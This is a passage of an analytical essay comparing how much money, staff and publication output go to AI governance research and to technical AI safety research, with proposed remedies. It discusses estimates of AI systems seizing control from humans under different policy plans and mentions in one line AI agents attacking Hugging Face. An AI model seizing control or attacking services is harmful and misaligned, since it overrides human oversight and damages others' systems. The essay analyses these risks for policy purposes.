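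The American count also suggests that the worldwide count misses many governance researchers. The American count includes more than 200 researchers in one country. The worldwide list has about 320 non-technical staff when advocates and public bodies are excluded, and its two largest remaining groups are British.

The ratio of technical to governance staff depends on which employers are included. The last two columns of this table exclude organizations classified in the worldwide count as advocacy, whistleblower support or watchdogs.

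| Employers included | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio | Non-technical without advocacy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, universities and start-ups | 479 | 384 | 1.2 | 299 | 1.6 |
| Plus developers' own teams | 569 | 404 | 1.4 | 319 | 1.8 |
| Plus public institutes | 620 | 489 | 1.3 | 404 | 1.5 |

The figures for developers are the least certain. The count includes only 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, partly because it was meant to cover only teams that work on safety full-time. If the real number were three times as high, the ratios in the bottom row would rise to 1.6 and 2.0.

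The classification of technical AI governance affects the count even more. The count includes 100 people who evaluate models at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI as technical staff. Much of their work serves governance, since regulators and auditors need their tests. If they were counted as non-technical, non-technical staff would outnumber technical staff by 589 to 520.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS page for fellowship applicants. The technical team's total was about 1.1 times the governance team's.

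Both figures include money for things other than research. The governance team also funds advocacy and field-building, which means recruiting, training and supporting people who work on AI safety. It counts evaluations and verification methods as governance, whereas the headcount includes evaluators on the technical side, so the ratios for money and people use different definitions of governance.

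A third figure is harder to interpret because it's unclear whether it includes governance. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million in commitments for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The total probably includes governance, since the post's examples include a $68 million grant to Epoch AI that the head of the governance team helped to recommend. In that case, at most $61 million of it went to AI work outside the two teams. If the total excludes governance, those three areas together got 2.5 times as much as governance did.

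Other funders don't divide their totals this way. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund typically gives $30–40 million a year. The priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donor, range from liability laws to controls built into hardware.

Adding these two to Coefficient Giving's $351 million makes about $446 million, although this may count some money twice because funders support each other's programs. The published totals don't show whether technical work or governance got more, because about 35% of the money ($156 million) doesn't clearly belong to either field. Technical work would have received 2.2 times as much as governance if that $156 million were all technical funding, and about half as much if it were all governance funding.

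Grants are hard to classify because a single grant can support more than one kind of work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes money from several of these funders for both research and field-building. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Some of those people may go into governance and others into technical research, so the grant doesn't fit either category.

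*A Genealogy of AI Safety* adds up individual grants instead of relying on funders' totals. For 2023, it finds $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, a ratio of 1.3. Field-building accounts for $326.1 million of the roughly $764 million in the paper's whole dataset, or 43%, partly because that category includes large government programs.

A single large grant can greatly change a year's funding total. In the dataset, governance funding rose 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, from only $0.4 million. But in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found a policy research center at Georgetown University, three times the governance total for 2023. The $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in 2017 included $30 million in general support for OpenAI.

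Grant totals also leave out what developers spend on their own teams. The headcount includes 90 technical and 20 governance staff at developers. If each costs $1 million a year, including computing, adding that spending to Coefficient Giving's two figures would raise them to $240 million for technical research and $160 million for governance, a ratio of 1.5.

Including AISI, a public institute, changes the ratio of technical to governance funding again, and the result depends on how its work is classified. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $159 million for AISI, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, and about $76 million from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation together. AISI alone now has nearly $90 million a year. Counting that money as technical funding, because AISI tests models, would raise the ratio to about 2.1. Counting it as governance funding, because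 those tests inform the government, would make the two fields about even.

Investors have put roughly another $268 million into safety start-ups. They expect a return, so they are unlikely to pay for a study of audit law.

Philanthropic totals for 2026 will be much larger and may be less balanced between governance and technical research. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI work. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Together, these two grants exceed the governance team's total for 2025.

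But Coefficient Giving is also expanding its policy work. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced a separate team for American AI policy, so anyone comparing 2026 with 2025 will have to combine two teams' grants. The funder expects each new grantmaker on that team to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year (*Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*).

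The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its AI program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. It is unclear how much of the money will go to research on rules and institutions. A regulator might also hesitate to rely on governance research funded by a major owner of an AI developer.

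### Publications

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of a language model, it classified 1,178 of them, about 12%, as research on safety and reliability.

Strauss and colleagues use "AI governance research" to mean research on safety and reliability before and after a model's release. Despite its title, their study therefore counts papers on training a model to refuse dangerous requests together with papers on audits, and doesn't count governance research separately.

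They found that companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of companies' papers and 6% of universities' papers dealt with released models in high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 22 papers concerned behavioral risks such as flattery and persuasion, but none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Just four papers in the database examined the filters and moderation systems that surround a model in a finished product.

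That gap is in which topics get studied, and hiring more governance researchers wouldn't necessarily close it. Measuring how often a hospital's chatbot invents a drug dosage, for example, requires technical and medical work. Regulators would benefit from the answer, but its absence doesn't show that anyone is neglecting research on audits or penalties.

In the sample studied by Strauss and colleagues, the closest thing to a count of governance papers is a keyword group for disclosure, which covers model cards (short documents that describe a model), audits and standards. After dividing credit for shared papers among institutions, they count 22 papers in this group and roughly 670 on safety and reliability, about 30 times as many.

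This does not measure the ratio of technical to governance research. The keywords would miss a paper on liability or licensing but pick up a purely technical method for auditing a model. The search also covered only 11 institutions, and only papers whose title or abstract used a term such as "language model", so it would miss a law professor's paper that referred only to "artificial intelligence", or a think tank's report. An OpenAI alignment paper with about 13,000 citations also seems to be missing from the technical data.

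Papers are also a poor measure of resources. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. Developers probably pay for much of this work themselves, and that spending doesn't appear in the grant records. Governance research, by contrast, received funding before it produced publications.

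| Yardstick | Technical to governance | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Staff worldwide, 2025 | 1.3 to 1, or 1.5 to 1 without advocacy | One person's estimates, with evaluators on the technical side |
| Coefficient Giving's grants, 2025 | 1.1 to 1 | The governance figure includes advocacy, field-building and evaluations |
| Individual grants, 2023 | 1.3 to 1 | Leaves out field-building, and one large grant can reverse the result |
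| Papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | About 30 to 1 | The keywords don't identify governance research |

The counts of people and grants are more useful than the count of papers. They suggest that governance research gets somewhat fewer resources than technical safety research, especially once developers' own teams are included, but they don't suggest that it gets only a small fraction.

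### What "under-resourced" should mean

Comparing the resources of governance and technical safety research doesn't show whether either field has enough. The worldwide headcount found about 1,100 people in both fields combined, roughly a third as many as OpenAI employed in 2025. Someone who expects frontier AI to cause serious harm could reasonably think both fields are much too small.

Equal spending doesn't buy equal effort either, because technical research often needs expensive computing. Suppose a technical researcher costs $600,000 a year including computing, and a governance researcher costs $200,000. The two Coefficient Giving teams' grants for 2025 would then pay for 250 technical researchers and 700 governance researchers, so governance would look well staffed despite getting slightly less money.

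For a donor, it is more useful to ask where the next dollar would do more good. In a simple model, doubling a field's budget always brings the same benefit, however large the budget already is. Let that benefit be *a* for governance and *b* for technical research, and let *G* and *T* be their current budgets. The next dollar does more good in governance if

*a*/*G* > *b*/*T*

With *G* at $140 million and *T* at $150 million, this is true if *a* is more than 93% of *b*. Someone who values doubling either field equally should therefore think governance is slightly under-resourced. Someone who values doubling governance research half as much as doubling technical research would give it half as much money as technical research, which is less than it has now. Someone who values it twice as much would give it about $193 million of the combined $290 million. Better counts would make *G* and *T*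 more accurate, but people disagree mostly about *a* and *b*, which nobody has measured.

Funders already apply something like this test. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a discussion from May 2026, a manager at Coefficient Giving explained that an organization could use more money productively but still fall short of the return the funder requires. If the funder required the same minimum return in both fields and had time to consider every proposal, it would expect the last dollar it gave to each to do about as much good. It would then consider neither field under-resourced relative to the other, even if one got much more money.

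But the funder says it doesn't have time to consider everything. According to the same manager, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The manager wrote this in a recruitment post and so had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, when a reader named five organizations that he thought could absorb another $10 million, the manager replied that groups can have funding gaps because they are waiting for review or because the funder can't keep reassessing their needs. Some good proposals in either field may therefore go unfunded, and the published totals don't show which field has more of them.

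When grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, the two fields should be compared by how much good another hour of that time would do in each. This could favor technical research if its proposals are larger, because one review can then direct more money. It could also favor governance if a small grant can start a new organization. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for both fields, expects a lot of new philanthropic money but too few organizations to absorb it. If that happens, a field's budget could grow quickly without making much more research possible.

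The answer also depends on what one compares governance research with. The man who compiled the American headcount thought governance had too many researchers for its few advocates, and he wanted many of the researchers to change jobs. He could be right even if governance research deserves more money relative to technical safety research.

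## Why do money and people go where they go, and is research the bottleneck?

In the worldwide headcount, technical safety staff outnumber governance staff by 4.5 to 1 at frontier developers, but by only about 1.2 to 1 at nonprofits, universities and start-ups. The developers' figures are uncertain, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

### What companies pay for

Some technical safety research also improves products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do what users asked. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that were predicted to rank highly. Human raters preferred a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which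 had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for the original training. The method came partly out of AI safety research, and OpenAI soon used a version of it to build ChatGPT.

A company gains nothing comparable from a study of audits or penalties. Suppose Halden, the invented company with the virus model, pays an economist to work out how large a fine would deter it from skipping tests. If the study is good, Halden may face a larger fine. Even a study that saved every developer money would give Halden no advantage over its competitors, who could read it for free.

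Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, which fits this explanation. It also fits a simpler one, that companies with many engineers tend to do engineering work. The profit motive can't explain everything, because developers also pay for tests that can delay a release. They may do so to protect their reputations, or because their researchers insist on it.

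### Pay and training

Technical expertise is concentrated "in a handful of companies", according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Reuel, Soder and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65% joined companies and more than 25% stayed in universities. Governments had not yet set up AI institutes, so their share may be higher now, but developers still pay far more.

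Junior researchers face a similar gap. Anthropic's first fellowship for outside safety researchers, announced in 2024, offered 10 to 15 places and paid $2,100 a week for six months, plus about $10,000 a month for computing. That year a three-month fellowship at GovAI, a British institute for governance research, paid £9,000 in total, or roughly $900 a week. These are only two programs, but someone who qualified for both would have earned less than half as much in governance.

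Technical work also has a clearer route in. A student can repeat a published experiment at home and see within days whether the result matches, but a student of audit law can't run an audit regime. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), written when the field was tiny, suggested that money for non-technical work had lagged because its pipeline was "less easily specified". Total spending doubled in 2016, from $3.3 million to $6.6 million, while budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20%.

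That explanation has probably become weaker. The number of non-technical staff seems to have grown faster than the number of technical staff since then, and people can move between the two kinds of work. The founder of ML4Good, which runs technical bootcamps in ten countries, says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work at places such as the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS, a research fellowship.

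### What universities reward

Governance research draws on law, economics and political science, and academics in these fields need publications that their own departments value. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, found that economists with three articles in the five leading journals received tenure at almost five times the rate of economists with similar output but none in those journals. These journals are unlikely to publish practical governance work, such as a memo on how California should sort incident reports.

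Journals are also slow. *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) found that business and economics papers took about 18 months from submission to publication, twice as long as chemistry papers. Machine-learning conferences usually accept or reject papers in about four months. By the time an economist's paper on a frontier model is published, the developer may have withdrawn the model.

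Work that crosses disciplines has a further disadvantage. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the more widely a proposal ranged across distant fields, the less likely it was to be funded. None of these three studies looked at AI governance. They make it plausible that universities discourage such work, but they don't show by how much. Reuel and colleagues see a similar disadvantage for computer scientists, who may progress more slowly toward tenure if they take on policy work.

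### Tax law and credit for results

American tax law limits how much charities may spend on lobbying. A charity that chooses the law's spending test may use 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million a year. A charity with a $2 million budget could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. Private foundations pay a tax on grants earmarked for lobbying. A group can register as a different kind of nonprofit and lobby without these limits, but its donors lose their tax deduction.

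These rules may help explain why there were so few advocates in the American headcount. They can't explain a shortage of governance research, because they don't apply to balanced analysis or to talks with an agency about how to implement a law. If anything, they push donors away from lobbying and toward research.

Donors also struggle to tell which policy grants worked. Suppose a $1 million grant raises a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 45%. That might be an excellent use of the money, but the bill will still probably fail, and if it passes, several other groups will claim credit. To detect an effect this small by ordinary statistical standards, a donor would have to compare about 1,500 bills that got such support with 1,500 similar bills that didn't.

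*The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding*, a 2022 post by a law student, made a related complaint that grantmakers with technical backgrounds find legal projects hard to judge and seldom explain why they reject them. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy had already given over $80 million for AI governance, and that two other funders also had staff with non-technical backgrounds. The student conceded that talent might be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's nearly equal grants to the two fields in 2025 also suggest that uncertainty about results hasn't stopped the largest funder.

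Company incentives and pay are the best supported of these causes. They would also be the hardest for a donor to change.

### The case for more advocates

More governance research would achieve little if nobody used it, and the man who compiled the American headcount argues that this is already the case. He counted 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He ranks work by its distance from a decision. Legislators change companies' incentives directly when they pass a law. Advocates persuade legislators, and other people draft the bills that advocates bring to them. Researchers who comment on drafts are one step further away, and those who develop general concepts are further still. He places most AI governance papers in these last two groups.

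His experience in Washington supports the claim that basic knowledge is missing, and filling the gaps he saw wouldn't require new research. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, a congressional office director asked him for material explaining what a data center is.

A simple model shows what his ratio would imply. Suppose the field's influence is proportional to

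√(*R* × *A*)

where *R* is the number of researchers and *A* the number of advocates. Research and advocacy then matter equally, and neither achieves anything alone. With 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, the result is about 106. If 73 of the researchers became advocates, both groups would have about 129 people and the result would be 129, a gain of 22%. That is worth having, but it assumes that people who chose to write papers would be as persuasive as the current advocates.

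The model also leaves out time. Advocates can use a good paper for years, which strengthens his argument, although papers on frontier AI go out of date faster than most. Advocates can also gain attention before they know what to ask for. In March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT alarmed many politicians, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some people in the field considered this a poor use of the attention and blamed a shortage of concrete proposals.

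### Political will

A 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues more broadly that good safety practices already exist, but companies don't apply them and governments don't enforce them because the people who decide on AI policy mostly don't believe there is a serious problem. Its author discloses running a think tank that does this kind of advocacy.

Some of the evidence is good. In the SaferAI grading, even the best company scored far below what it could reach by copying its competitors. By the essay's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it. Governments and organizations sent 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, and a search for exact phrases found mentions of extinction or a similar catastrophe in fewer than 1% of them. A reader who looked for any concern about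 loss of control found it in about 7%.

Advocacy sometimes works quickly. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI approached members of the Canadian Parliament, organized a cross-party group that signed a public statement, and prompted hearings on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). But the essay cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that advocates must keep coming back, though one could also conclude that each changed mind is expensive. The research concerned voters, so it may not apply to officials.

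### What the takeover estimates mean

The essay cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to show how much political will could achieve. He estimated the risk of AI systems seizing control from humans at about 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company try to get safety measures adopted. Under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and slower development, he estimated it at about 7%.

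The agreement is known as Plan A. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes four plans, from an agreement between the United States and China (Plan A) to companies racing with hardly any government oversight (Plan D). He thinks Plan A is the best and the least likely to happen. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a detailed version that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The project's *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Greenblatt was a co-author, and his estimate of the risk under Plan A had by then risen to about 19%. On the new numbers, the agreement would remove 58% of the risk, down from 84% on the old ones.

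These numbers are one well-informed person's tentative judgments, and there are no past cases to calculate them from. Other informed people disagree widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the whole scenario implausible and doubts that superintelligence would bring anything close to unlimited power.

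The estimates also don't isolate the effect of political will. A world that signs such an agreement probably differs from ours in other ways. For example, its governments may be more competent or have seen more frightening evidence. Part of the lower risk would come from those differences, and part from technical researchers, who would have more time and more companies willing to use their results.

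A donor most needs to know how much a grant would change the chance of an agreement, which Greenblatt's estimates don't cover. Suppose the chance is 10%. A campaign that raised it to 12% would cut the risk of takeover by 0.02 × 26, or about 0.5 percentage points. Research on verification that lowered the risk under an agreement from 19% to 14% would cut the overall risk by 0.10 × 5, also 0.5 points. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures could reasonably fund either the campaign or the research.

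### Questions the new laws leave open

Once a law has passed, officials need answers that advocates can't provide. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that California still has to settle which companies its law covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports. The state must also publish its criteria for auditors by 1 May 2027. Whoever drafts them must decide, for example, what experience an auditor needs before judging tests of a model's hacking ability. A ten-page memo on that question could affect every later audit if it arrived a few months before the deadline, but it would be almost useless after it.

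This kind of research bears much more directly on decisions than most of the papers the headcount's compiler criticized. Some institutes already do it. GovAI hosts the report by Ziosi and coauthors on its website and has also published briefs by Alan Chan. They cover how AI agents should label their activity under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and the descriptions of intended model behavior that the EU's code of practice requires.

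Despite its title, the political-will essay calls for research on what the EU AI Office should demand of companies, and for checks on the risk thresholds that companies publish. Its author objects mainly to studying risks that people already understand well enough to act on.

Events since July have partly tested the essay's argument. The essay, finished just as OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, warned against relying on a crisis to make governments act. Within five months the European Commission had demanded information, California had sued, and six companies had signed the White House Accord. The Accord has no penalties because nobody agreed to any, which supports the essay on that point. But the companies also promised to hire auditors a month before their own deadline for minimum standards, so the standards weren't ready when there was political will to act.

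### Three shortages

People who argue about "the bottleneck" often mean different shortages. One is of agenda-setting research, which identifies dangers and suggests what kind of rule might reduce them. Another is of implementation research, which turns a chosen rule into definitions, tests and procedures. A third is of the people needed to use both kinds of research, including advocates, regulators and auditors. Which of these is scarcest depends on the decision being made.

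| Decision | What seems scarcest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A federal law on frontier AI in the United States | Political agreement, and advocates who can build it | Congress already has several bills to choose from |
| California's criteria for auditors | Implementation research | The law exists, the deadline is close, and there is no agreed way to judge an auditor's skill |
| The EU's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff who can evaluate models | Some of the Commission's powers depend on its own evaluation |
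| An agreement between the United States and China | Political agreement, then verification tools | Neither country will keep a promise if it can't check the other's |
| Rules for AI that automates AI research | Agenda-setting research | It is unclear which duty would help |

The advocates' case is strongest in the first row, while the last row is the best argument for continuing to fund exploratory work. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list AI that fully automates AI research among the new problems California will have to address, and legislators will not learn what to require from lobbying.

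The agreement with China shows why the order matters. Marsh wants the United States to start a registry of AI chips now and to develop equipment that lets a data center run approved models but not train new ones. Both would be harder to arrange later, because China is building its own supply of chips and the world's stock keeps growing. Installing and checking the equipment would take a few thousand vetted people, who would need training first. If researchers waited for the two presidents to agree, the presidents might have no way to verify their agreement.

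Regulators can miss serious risks when they lack people who understand the technology. Reuel and colleagues recount that engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration didn't fully understand the flight-control software later involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer review. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. The agency already had clear authority and decades of research, so more research or advocacy would not have solved the problem.

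### Remedies

Joint teams of engineers and lawyers would help most with implementation. Without an engineer, a lawyer might write that an auditor must test "the model" and miss that Halden could keep the audited model and switch off its filters. Engineers working without lawyers might propose a test that a court would reject. The Carnegie report had a joint team of legal scholars, policy researchers and people from technical organizations. Since ordinary review panels tend to mark down proposals that cross disciplines, a funder could set aside money for joint projects and have both kinds of expert review them. The law student's 2022 post proposed something similar for non-technical work.

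Secondments are the fastest way to bring expertise into government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an American federal agency can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and state governments for up to two years, with a possible extension. The home employer can keep paying most of the salary, which gets around the cap on federal pay. Funding 50 secondees at $300,000 each would cost a foundation $15 million a year, as much as the American evaluation center's whole budget for 2026. Marsh also suggests a reserve corps of AI experts whom the government could call up in an emergency.

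Borrowed staff leave just as they have learned the job, and they may avoid offending whoever pays them. Marsh warns that good candidates will stay away if managers give them little freedom, or if an administration hires only people who share its politics. The removal of Collin Burns from the American center supports that warning. A secondment program would therefore work better alongside permanent posts than in place of them.

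Universities could help without spending much by counting policy memos and advisory work toward tenure. This would take years to have much effect, but it would address a cause that fellowships don't. Funders could also help train advocates. According to the political-will essay, lobbyists have no training route comparable to those for researchers. A donor who wants one advocate for every researcher will therefore have to recruit from outside the field or retrain people.

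Independent funding matters most for research that could cost developers money, such as studies of penalties or of auditors' leniency. Governments can secure this independence without excluding industry money. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, gets about half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. The institute commissioned an independent team to reanalyze the original data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, which were expensive for industry.

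A similar institute for AI could choose its own projects and publish the results without a developer's permission. Carmakers contribute voluntarily, but a legislature could make AI developers pay. A levy of 0.01% on three companies with $40 billion in turnover each would raise $12 million a year, enough for 60 governance researchers at $200,000 each. The institute would also need a legal right to see developers' incident logs and audit reports. The team that reanalyzed the pollution studies could settle that dispute only because it had the original data.
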